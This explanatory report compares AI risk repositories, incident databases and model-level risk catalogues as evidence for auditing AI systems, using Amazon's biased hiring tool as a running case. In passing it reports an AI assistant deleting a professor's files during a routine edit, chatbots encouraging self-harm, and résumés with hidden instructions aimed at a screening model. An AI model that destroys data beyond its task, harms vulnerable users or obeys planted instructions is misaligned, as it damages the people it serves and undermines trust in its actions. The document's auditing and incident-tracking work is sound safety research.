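# AI risk repositories, incident databases and model-level risk catalogues: what each contributes to auditing AI systems

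## What the three kinds of record are and what an audit needs from them

Researchers, volunteers and developers keep three main kinds of public record of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems have caused harm or might cause it. A risk repository lists risks taken from published frameworks, which are papers and reports that list the dangers of AI, and groups them into common categories. An incident database contains reported cases of harm or near harm, mostly from the news. A model-level catalogue lists risks or flaws along with the model or dataset each one concerns. An auditor, who checks an AI system against stated criteria, could use all three.

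### One harm, three entries

Take a hiring tool that ranks women lower than equally qualified men.

In a risk repository, this harm appears as a category. The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts risks with two taxonomies, or fixed sets of categories. The domain taxonomy covers types of hazard and harm, and it puts the hiring tool under "unfair discrimination and misrepresentation". The causal taxonomy records whether a human or the AI causes the risk, whether they do so on purpose, and whether it happens before or after deployment. According to MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks*, the repository gives quotations and page numbers from its source documents. An auditor who traces an entry back therefore finds an argument that AI can discriminate, which may be a good argument even if no such hiring tool has ever existed.

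An incident database ties each harm to a date and a company. Entry 37 in the AI Incident Database, *Amazon’s Experimental Hiring Tool Allegedly Displayed Gender Bias in Candidate Rankings*, covers a tool that Amazon reportedly worked on between 2014 and 2017 and trained on ten years of résumés, largely from men. The tool learned to mark down the term "women's" and graduates of certain all-women's colleges. Amazon's repairs did not guarantee fairness, and the company dropped the project. The editors date the incident to 10 August 2016, list women who applied to Amazon among those harmed, and attach 34 reports.

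That last number needs care because much of the coverage it counts repeats one investigation, Reuters' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), which drew on five people familiar with the project. Slate, Mashable and Silicon Republic all credit Reuters in the opening lines of their versions.

In a model-level catalogue, the entry would be a short warning beside the model's name. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collects such warnings from model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's uses, test results and limits. It reports that developers commonly mention bias in models for hiring, healthcare and other sensitive areas. The entries it quotes are terse, such as "outputs realistic faces" for a text-to-video model. An invented example for a hiring model might be "may rank female candidates lower".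 Such an entry would give an auditor a model to test, but almost no information about who was harmed or how.

Amazon's tool is unlikely to be in that catalogue, because the company built it for internal use and Rao and colleagues collected only cards that developers had posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The three records therefore cover the same category of harm here, but not necessarily the same system. Software has already labelled the Amazon case with MIT's categories, so an auditor can move from the category to the case. One of those labels is "post-deployment", which is an odd fit for a tool described as experimental in the entry's title.

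### Risk, hazard, harm and incident

Most of the vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets widely used policy standards. Harm is damage that a person, group, organisation, society or the environment has suffered. Risk is the chance that an AI system causes harm, whether or not any has yet occurred. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) also includes severity, treating risk as a function of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences would be. An auditor with a limited budget needs to consider both probability and severity.

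An AI incident, in the OECD's definition, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of one of these types:

- injury or damage to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
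- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards and note that a hazard can lie in a system's design, training or operating context as well as in the model. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps these definitions and bases a reporting form on them. The form has 29 criteria, seven of which are mandatory.

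In the Amazon case, the training data, a decade of résumés mostly from men, was a hazard from the day the engineers chose it. Whether an incident followed depends on what recruiters did with the rankings. Amazon reportedly says they never relied solely on the tool, so they may have relied on it somewhat. If the scores kept even a few women from getting an interview, the case is an incident under the OECD's wording. If recruiters ignored the scores, it looks more like a near miss. The editors of the AI Incident Database did not have to settle this, because they accept alleged harms and near harms.

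### Auditing a model and auditing a system

A model is the trained network. A system is the model plus its software, data access, users and safeguards. An audit is a structured check of an AI system against stated criteria, with evidence that another party could examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from evaluation within an audit. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a vendor's claim that its tool never receives an applicant's gender. Evaluation measures or characterises something, such as the gap between men's and women's scores.

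An auditor could test the hiring model alone by writing pairs of résumés that differ only in the phrase "women's chess club" and comparing their scores. This test would probably have exposed the behaviour in Amazon's tool. To audit the deployed system, the auditor also has to find out which applicants reach a recruiter's screen, whether the recruiter sees a score or only a shortlist, how often anyone overrides it, and where complaints go. The two audits can produce different results. A biased model does little damage if nobody reads its output. Even if the model passes every paired test, the system can still disadvantage women, for example if an earlier filter discards applicants with career breaks, many of whom are mothers.

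Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a conclusion about the whole that rests on a test of one part. To avoid it, they want auditors to examine the company as well as the system, including its internal use of models, its information security and how its managers make safety decisions. But they limit the proposal to developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. For an employer that licenses such a model to screen applicants, they recommend separate checks specific to the sector and the deployment. They add that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has audited the underlying model.

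### The stages of an audit

Auditors divide their work in different ways, but five stages cover most of it.

| Stage | What the auditor has to find out | For the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which harms could this system cause, and to whom? | Is the audit about bias only, or also about privacy and plain error? |
| Priorities | Which harms are likely or severe enough to test first? | Have similar tools harmed applicants, and how many people does this one score? |
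| Tests | Under what conditions would the failure appear? | Which words, colleges or career patterns should the test résumés vary? |
| Findings | Does the evidence show a breach of the criteria, and can someone else check it? | How large is the score gap, on which version of the model? |
| Follow-up | Did the repair work, and what has changed since? | Does the gap return after retraining? |

Breadth matters most when setting an audit's scope. MIT Sloan recommends the Risk Repository to auditors, saying that earlier risk frameworks are much less comprehensive. Auditors can then check the list of risks against incident records. Brundage and colleagues propose four risk categories for frontier audits: intentional misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on AI. They compared these with the 300 most recent cases in the AI Incident Database.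 The categories covered every case except those outside frontier AI, such as Waymo's self-driving cars, and those without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a machine-learning book. This is useful but fairly weak support for the categories, because any set this broad would miss very little.

In *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from the MIT group behind the repository, Thompson gives each of the group's projects a separate purpose. The repository is for finding out what the risks are, and incident tracking is for finding out which harms already occur. To decide which risks deserve priority, the group instead asked more than 270 experts to judge likelihood and severity. Thompson also warns that most incidents of harm from AI go unreported, which is a good reason not to rank risks directly from incident counts.

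Once testing starts, the auditor needs detail, and the quality of an entry matters more than the kind of record it comes from. The Amazon case comes from the news, but it includes a word and a type of college that an auditor could put into test résumés. Some developers' warnings are just as usable. Rao and colleagues quote one about "texts longer than 128 tokens" (tokens are the chunks into which a model splits text), but they also quote one that is too vague to test, "makes mistakes".

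An audit's findings have to concern the system in its present state, so none of the three kinds of record can supply them. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to set out scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. They also warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing models and the software around them. Findings should therefore state the conditions under which they hold, and lapse when those conditions fail. A serious incident would be one reason for a fresh review, so incident records are also useful at follow-up. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists matching uses for them: preventing repeats, surfacing new risks and evaluating safety measures.

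### Who audits frontier AI in late 2026

Brundage and colleagues define an audit strictly, requiring deep access to non-public information, and by that definition nobody was auditing AI systems as of December 2025. There was only a patchwork of voluntary assessments. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested some models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. Most other evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. The independent evaluator METR reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, count that review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four assurance levels.

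The US government has since added two voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which, as Newsday (2026) reported, federal agencies can vet the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Then in September came the White House accord on AI, which set out four commitments without dates. The dates followed on 3 December, when officials met the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has undertaken:

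- by 31 December 2026, to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls
- by 31 January 2027, to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance

The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the dates is also awkward, because an audit needs criteria and the companies are to hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. It is also unclear what the auditors would examine. The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, describes the auditor as monitoring "model safety", which could mean testing only the model or something much closer to the company-wide audit that Brundage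 and colleagues have in mind.

### The claim that the records complement each other

Rao and colleagues argue that the three kinds of record "complement each other" and together would form a shared knowledge base. In their account, the MIT repository and the AI Incident Database provide depth and examples of broad, systemic harm, while their own catalogue, with its links to particular models and datasets, can serve as a detailed reference for systematic audits.

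An auditor could read the repository and skip the catalogue if developers' warnings only repeated published research. Rao and colleagues find that developers write mostly about bias and technical failure, researchers give more room to effects on society, and the news cases contain more fraud and manipulation than either group's lists. Some of that difference may come from how people compile each record, since newspapers rarely cover harms that build up slowly. Even where the emphases differ, a record is useful in an audit only if it changes what the auditor tests or concludes.

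The records may also be too unlike each other to combine. Rao and colleagues found no standard way to report AI risks. Repository entries are often long narratives, catalogue entries are often brief and vague, and incident entries concern specific uses and victims. A catalogue entry such as "outputs realistic faces" describes a capability that could lead to a romance scam, a forged political video or no harm at all, so it is unclear which incidents an auditor should link it to. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds that definitions of an incident differ on whether unrealised harm counts. It lists the mismatch between forward-looking risk categories and records of past events as an unsolved problem. It treats the number of competing taxonomies as less of a concern, because categories for causes and categories for harms serve different purposes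 and one database can hold both.

Records can also complement each other and still share a gap. Rao and colleagues concede that end users, affected communities and specialists in fields such as healthcare and finance are missing from all three sources. This could matter a great deal in hiring, where a rejected applicant seldom learns that a score led to the rejection. Journalists may then find no complaint to report, and nothing may prompt the developer to write a warning.

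Rao and colleagues compared the records category by category but did not use them in an audit. The direct test would be to give some auditors one kind of record and others all three, then compare how many real faults each group finds in the same system.

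## Risk repositories: evidence from published frameworks

Of the three kinds of record, a risk repository is the least directly connected to actual AI systems. It shows which risks people thought worth naming in published frameworks, so its value to an auditor depends on which frameworks were included and how the compilers classified the risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository documents both in detail.

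### Building the MIT repository

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic review, a literature search whose rules the researchers register beforehand. They added two exclusion rules later. In April 2024 they searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for work that combined a term for AI with a word such as "taxonomy" or "framework" and a word such as "risk" or "harm". They also followed citations forwards and backwards and asked experts what they had missed. This produced 17,288 records.

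Two reviewers screened 7,945 of the 17,288 records and left the rest unread. They first judged a random sample of 264 titles and abstracts. ASReview, a screening program, used their choices to rank the remaining records by likely relevance, and updated the ranking as they worked. The reviewers stopped once they had passed some minimum totals and found 50 irrelevant records in a row. As a check, the team had picked four key papers that the screening should find, but one was still several thousand places down the queue. They attributed this to a bug, switched to a different learning model, and found the missing paper within the new model's first two records. This gives less assurance that the screening found relevant papers the team didn't already know about.

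The team then assessed 91 full texts and kept 43: 21 from the database search, 13 from citations and 9 from experts' suggestions. Since then the repository has grown through recommendations. By December 2025 the team had considered another 122 documents and accepted 31, for a total of 74, of which 40 were included because somebody suggested them. A framework is therefore less likely to be included if its authors are not known to the people making suggestions, and one that exists only in Chinese cannot be included. The rules also exclude frameworks about a single sector or place, so an auditor of hiring software will not find one written for hiring. Slattery and colleagues suggest that users in narrow fields, such as medical diagnostics, may do better with specialised taxonomies.

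Five team members copied the risks from each document into a spreadsheet, keeping the original wording and page numbers. This gave 1,725 entries. Each entry is a category or subcategory from one of the documents, so a paper with "privacy risks" as a heading and "leaking sensitive information" beneath it can supply two entries.

The size of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's repository depends on the version. The first version, from August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 frameworks. Version 4 added the latest nine frameworks, according to the initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). In June 2026 the initiative still gave the older total of 65 frameworks on its home page, so an auditor who cites the repository should say which version they used.

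### Two taxonomies made from older ones

Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries using "best fit" framework synthesis. In this method, researchers choose the published framework that best suits their purpose and sort their data into it. They then look for themes among the items that don't fit, revise the framework to accommodate those themes, and sort again until every relevant item has a place. This is quicker than developing categories from scratch, but the team acknowledges that the starting framework shapes the rest of the analysis.

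They did this twice, because some of the frameworks they had collected explained how risks arise and others described the resulting harms. For causes they started from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who asked whether an AI became dangerous before or after deployment, and whether on purpose, by mistake, through its environment or independently. Coders found "cause" too broad to apply, so they replaced it with "actor". A reviewer then objected that a tool is not an actor, any more than a gun is, and "actor" became "entity". The finished Causal Taxonomy has three fields, and each entry gets one value in each:

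- entity: human, AI, or other (including interactions between the two and unclear cases)
- intent: intentional, unintentional, or other
- timing: pre-deployment, post-deployment, or other

The team could code 1,480 entries (86%) this way. Most of the rest either gave too little information or did not describe a risk. One read only "Governance - Regulation".

The MIT taxonomy of harms started from one by Laura Weidinger and others at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) introduced the DeepMind taxonomy, which was revised in 2022. It has six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards such as leaks of private data, misinformation, malicious uses, harms from human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. The 2022 version lists 20 risks and marks ten as "observed" and ten, including fraud, as "anticipated".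 The MIT taxonomy has no such label, though an auditor would want to know which of the listed risks have already caused harm.

When the MIT team applied the DeepMind categories to a first batch of 100 entries, they found no good place for technical failures, attacks on AI systems, races between developers or regulatory failures. They added a seventh domain for safety and failures, along with new subdomains elsewhere. They later separated dangerous capabilities from AI that pursues its own goals. The Domain Taxonomy now has 24 subdomains, and the team could place 1,506 entries (87%) in it.

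| Domain | Subdomains | Share of entries | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; polluted information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | 5% | 47% |
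| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralisation; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 19% | 77% |
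| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 26% | 78% |

The first six domains are still recognisable as DeepMind's six areas. If the team had started from a framework about catastrophic risks, an auditor would probably see fewer rows about what language models write and more about loss of control.

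### Coding one risk by hand

Both of these invented entries could describe Amazon's hiring tool:

- Entry A: "Once in use, a screening model may inadvertently rank qualified women lower than men."
- Entry B: "Developers may train a screening model on résumés mostly from men without noticing the imbalance."

| Field | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | Human |
| Intent | Unintentional | Unintentional |
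| Timing | Post-deployment | Pre-deployment |
| Subdomain | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | The same, or unequal performance across groups |

The codes differ because the MIT coders classify each risk as its author presents it and try not to infer anything more. A vaguer entry, such as "hiring tools may be biased", would get "other" for both intent and timing.

The repository's coders attributed 42% of all risks to AI and 38% to humans, and placed 62% after deployment and 13% before. Among entries on unfair discrimination, they attributed 71% to AI and only 13% to humans. These figures partly reflect whether an author made the model or its developer the subject of the sentence, so they don't show that developers are seldom to blame for discrimination. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address the risks attributed to humans with training requirements and those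 attributed to AI with technical standards. The coding seems too weak a basis for this, since the same hiring tool can be coded either way.

### Three layers at which to test a risk

Neither MIT taxonomy tells an auditor where to look for evidence of a risk. For that, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, propose three layers of evaluation, each of which brings in more context. They use misinformation as their example:

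- At the capability layer, evaluators test the AI system and its technical parts in isolation. They might measure how often it produces factual errors.
- At the human interaction layer, they study people using the system. Whether anyone believes an error depends on who is reading, for what purpose, and whether the application marks its output as synthetic.
- At the systemic impact layer, they look at effects on society, such as lost trust in shared media. These depend partly on whether a country has institutions that check facts.

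The layers apply across the risk categories, so an auditor could test most subdomains at all three. For the hiring tool, an auditor could test capability with paired résumés and watch recruiters to see whether they follow the scores. At the systemic layer, the concern would be that many employers license the same model and all reject an applicant it scores too low.

Weidinger and colleagues take the idea from safety engineering, where checking components separately and adding up the results worked for constrained industrial processes but not for systems in which people and software interact freely. Calling a system safe on the basis of capability tests alone would be what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. The boundaries between the layers are loose. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of adversarial testing, which measures both what a system can do and how hard it would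 be for a malicious user to make it do so.

### What the counts measure

The percentages in the repository show how often authors name a risk. Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks interact.

AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could themselves come to harm, appears in two documents, or 3% of frameworks. This may only mean that most authors defined harm as something that happens to people, and it isn't evidence about whether an AI system can suffer. Multi-agent risks, such as AI agents that collude on prices or block one another, appear in five documents, or 7%, most likely because most of the frameworks concern language models and many were written before agents were in wide use. The MIT team added a multi-agent category only after its three documented rounds of revision. The published lists will therefore be of little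 help in auditing a system made of many agents.

Counting entries gives different results from counting documents. False or misleading information appears in 37% of documents but makes up 3% of all entries, the same share as multi-agent risks. A few documents that divide one subject finely can add as many entries as dozens that mention another subject once.

The documents are not independent sources of evidence either. Three of the 74 are successive papers by the DeepMind group. Two of the nine frameworks in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's December 2025 update are built from incident reports, one from 499 incidents involving generative AI and the other from 135 involving chatbots. Some of the agreement between the repository and incident databases therefore comes from shared material.

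### Asking experts which risks matter most

The MIT AI Risk Initiative surveyed 272 experts to add the missing priorities, and summarised the answers in *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. It ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

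Each expert rated only the subdomains they knew about, so the number of raters per subdomain ranged from 34 to 163. To estimate the harm from each risk over the next five years, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democratic norms. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that governments and companies also take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

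If nothing changes, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. These were the five with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | Share of repository documents that name it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 26% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 21% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 60% |
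| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 41% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 37% |

The last column shows that a risk's frequency in the repository is a poor guide to its severity. Competitive dynamics accounts for about 1% of the entries but ties for the top score. Unfair discrimination appears in more documents than any other subdomain but is not among the five. The order within the five means very little, since their scores differ by at most 0.05.

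The experts expected pragmatic measures to reduce the severity of every risk, but they still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. They considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable groups, and information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. They gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

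These probabilities are probably too high. Some experts volunteered, each expert rated risks in their own specialism, and earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than good generalist forecasters do. The threshold is also uneven, because a loss of $100 billion is a far smaller disaster than a million deaths. The probabilities can't be added together, because one event could count under several risks. The ranking is more useful than the percentages, though it also depends on the question. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but 8th when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most.

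The survey could not fill the gap on AI welfare. None of the ten areas of harm on its scale included harm to an AI, and experts struggled to answer. The team left the AI welfare ratings out of its main charts and warned against treating the low scores as a conclusion about the risk.

The ratings are also hard to apply to an audit of one system, because the experts judged harm to the whole world. An arms race is not a relevant risk when auditing a hiring tool, and discrimination is still the obvious thing to test first. The experts' ratings by sector are more useful to an auditor. For instance, they rated health care highly vulnerable to discrimination, loss of privacy and overreliance, so an auditor of a diagnostic tool could start with those risks.

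### A second taxonomy: IBM's AI Risk Atlas

IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a taxonomy, is one of the 74 documents that Slattery and colleagues have already mapped onto their categories. It includes risks from all seven domains and 16 of the 24 subdomains. The average framework covers eight subdomains, and the broadest covers 20.

The Atlas's eight gaps are loss of consensus reality, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, competitive dynamics, AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities, AI welfare, and multi-agent risks. The experts rated four of these among the five most severe risks. The MIT coders also marked none of the Atlas's risks as clearly intentional, although it includes fraud and attacks on AI systems. These gaps might not matter to a bank buying a customer-service chatbot, but they would be serious in an audit of a company that trains frontier models. An auditor of such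 a company would need to know to consult other sources.

Software can make such comparisons easier. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has a prototype, the AI Risk Navigator, that links its risk categories to incidents, laws, mitigations and the expert ratings.

### Overlap, repetition and checklists

The MIT domains overlap, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. AI-generated disinformation could go under misinformation or malicious use, and an AI that helps somebody make a bioweapon fits under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The coders put each entry in the single most relevant subdomain. This means each entry is counted only once, but an auditor who reads only one subdomain can miss relevant entries in another. The coding also relies heavily on judgement. One person coded each entry, discussing it with colleagues where necessary, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would choose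 the same codes. Small differences in the number of entries between subdomains are therefore not meaningful. Overlap does little harm when scoping an audit, because reading about a risk twice takes only a few minutes, while missing it could make the audit fail.

Some of the repetition is deliberate. Authors use "privacy" both for a model that leaks its training data and for freedom from government surveillance, and they use different names for the same problem. The MIT team keeps each author's wording so that readers can see these differences, which merging the duplicates would hide. The figure of 1,725 is therefore not a count of distinct risks and should not be quoted as one.

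Slattery and colleagues recommend using the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, and say that organisations can show due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant one. A company could do that by writing 24 reassuring paragraphs without running any tests. The checklist does broaden a review, because most alternatives are shorter, and a reviewer who works through all 24 headings will at least consider risks that a typical framework leaves out. But even with a complete list, a reviewer can miss failures that arise when risks combine. Weidinger and colleagues make the same criticism of checking components one at a time. For example, a biased score and an overworked recruiter may each look tolerable on separate lines but do real damage together. The checklist is a defensible way to start an audit, provided that the auditor tests for every risk kept on the list.

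### Setting the scope of an audit

An auditor of the hiring tool could go through the 24 subdomains in an afternoon. They would quickly exclude weapons and AI welfare, and keep discrimination, unequal performance, privacy and lack of transparency. They would also keep some that an auditor focused on bias might have forgotten, such as overreliance by recruiters, or security, since an applicant could hide instructions to the model in a résumé. If the auditor writes down why each subdomain is included or excluded, another party can examine those reasons.

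The subdomain names are too broad to test, so the auditor next needs to read the entries beneath them. The Causal Taxonomy is most useful here as a source of questions, because an auditor can take a risk already in scope and change one field at a time. Only 2% of the entries on unfair discrimination describe it as intentional, so a scope based on the most common entries would assume that the employer does not mean to discriminate. Changing "unintentional" to "intentional" raises the possibility that an employer has set the tool to screen out older applicants. Testing paired résumés on the vendor's default settings would not reveal this, so the auditor would need to see the employer's own configuration.

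## Incident databases: evidence from reported cases

Incident databases can show an auditor whether anyone has reportedly suffered a harm, whereas risk repositories only help the auditor decide which harms to look for. Three public incident databases cover AI in general: the AI Incident Database (AIID), maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative; the AIAAIC Repository, short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies; and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). AIID relies on human editors to select its entries, while AIM uses language models. This difference affects how many entries each contains and how far an auditor can trust them.

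### From a court filing to a database record

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing AI-generated legal errors in a New York bankruptcy case, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) discusses this filing several times in its instructions to AIID's editors, so it is a convenient case to follow.

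The process begins with a report, which in AIID means one source document, such as a news article, a court filing or a social media post. The person submitting it enters its address, title, author, dates and full text. Editors remove advertisements and menus but don't change the wording. Atherton and McGregor prefer the first source for a new incident to be a public primary document, such as a court filing, rather than a news story that rewrites someone else's reporting. Few contributors seem to search systematically. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that most submit articles about incidents that they happen to come across. By mid-2026 AIID had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named people had sent 4,932 of them.

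An editor then checks that the source describes a specific event, that an AI system helped cause it, that somebody suffered harm or nearly did, and that the evidence is adequate. To judge causation, the editor asks whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The bankruptcy motion qualifies as an incident because the errors reached a court and burdened the people involved in the case. If a lawyer had caught the errors in a private draft, the editors would normally have left the motion out of the database.

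Next, the editor searches for an existing record of the same event. If there is none, the editor gives the event an incident ID, a number shared by all later reports about it. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), AIID's founders took some inspiration from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list that gives each known software flaw its own identifier. If a story appeared months later about a sanction against the firm, it would be added to the existing record. A similar mistake by another firm would be a separate event. Editors could mark it as a "variant" if the same tool had failed in much the same way and done similar harm, but if the tool is undisclosed, they should only link the two records as related.

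The editors write the title, date and description themselves. In this case, the title states as fact that the motion "Contained AI-Generated Legal Errors". For a pending lawsuit, they would add "allegedly" or "reportedly". The date should be that of the event or, as a last resort, the publication date of the first source. The description is one paragraph of about 500 characters. The editors also tag who built the system, who used it, whom it harmed and what kind of system it was, pairing specific names with general classes so that users can find similar cases.

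| Field | Specific tag | General class |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | None, unless a source names the company | Generative AI developers, if the sources establish that much |
| Deployer | Sullivan & Cromwell LLP | Law firms |
| Harmed parties | The bankruptcy court; parties in the Prince Global case | Courts; parties to legal proceedings |
| Implicated system | The product, if known | AI-assisted legal drafting systems |

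AIID's editors record public allegations and do not investigate them. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, they may reclassify the record or remove it. They can also merge tags, which changes a company's incident count without any new incident. An auditor who cites AIID should therefore give the date of access.

### What each database admits

| | AIID | AIAAIC | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
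| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part | Public events that cause or could cause harm, and controversies | Incidents (actual harm) and hazards (plausible future harm), with separate labels |
| Where cases come from | Submissions that human editors check | Public submissions | A news feed that language models sort |
| Size | 1,460 incidents (mid-2026) | "1,000+" incidents and controversies (an old figure) | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (November 2026) |

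The AIID total comes from Mengesha and colleagues and is almost double the 2024 figure of just over 750. They also counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM), which has added more than 4,000 entries since then. The AIAAIC figure, which beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies* quotes from AIAAIC's own site, is probably far too low by now. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2022) already reported over 850 examples in the repository.

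AIM can grow this quickly because software does the work. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

1. Event Registry, a news service, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. AIM takes the events tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day.
2. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm. The larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
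3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the commonest label. If two of an incident's three articles read as hazards, it becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes the title, summary and labels from three of the articles. It also checks whether the event belongs with any of the ten most similar entries already in AIM.

AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later article about the same event may become a separate entry. A sanction against Sullivan & Cromwell, for example, could appear in AIM as a new case. Mengesha and colleagues looked for US cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries in AIM, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and composite stories (articles about a pattern rather than an event). The problem is milder in AIID, where six of the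 12 matches for that year were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were composite stories.

The definitions matter most in borderline cases. In November 2026 AIM added one in which Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, deleted a year's worth of lecture notes and a syllabus belonging to the law professor William Baude, who had asked it for a routine edit. The files were later recoverable. Whether this is an incident depends on the database:

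- **AIM** labels it an incident, on the grounds that deleting the files already harmed the professor's property. Someone who thought that the recovery had prevented any real harm would call it a near miss, which Perset and Aranda class as a hazard.
- **AIID** accepts near harm as well as harm, so its editors could admit the case under either reading. They would still have to decide whether it was worse than an ordinary inconvenience. To count as near harm, the rescue must also come from outside the system, so a built-in undo function that worked as designed would not qualify.
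- **AIAAIC** covers a sudden public "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis" that causes or might cause harm, in the definition that Sidhu and colleagues quote. The deletion fits, but it would not have done so if the professor had kept quiet about it.

AIM's hazards can be much further removed from any harm. Entries from the same week include a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components. AIID's editors would normally exclude a forecast. They file a risk with no qualifying event as an "issue", not an incident.

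AIM's labels can also contradict its own summaries. In one entry, the summary of a police warning in Hyderabad describes AI-assisted attacks as causing "significant financial fraud", but AIM labels the event a hazard, with the explanation that no harm has occurred. An auditor who needs cases of actual harm should use AIM's incident filter as a rough sort and then read the articles.

### Labels for the harm and labels for its cause

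AIID's basic fields record the event and the parties involved. For more analytical information, users depend on taxonomies that outside groups have contributed, some of which classify harms and others causes.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University created the main harm taxonomy for AIID. CSET requires four elements: someone or something that experienced harm, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Some AIID incidents lack at least one of these elements, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page. CSET's annotators also distinguish tangible harm, which involves observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. They separate harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur, which can be difficult to do from news reports. In the AI Incident Database results for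 CSET's first taxonomy, annotators recorded harm in 41 of 100 incidents and a near miss in 15, and marked the other 44 "unclear/unknown".

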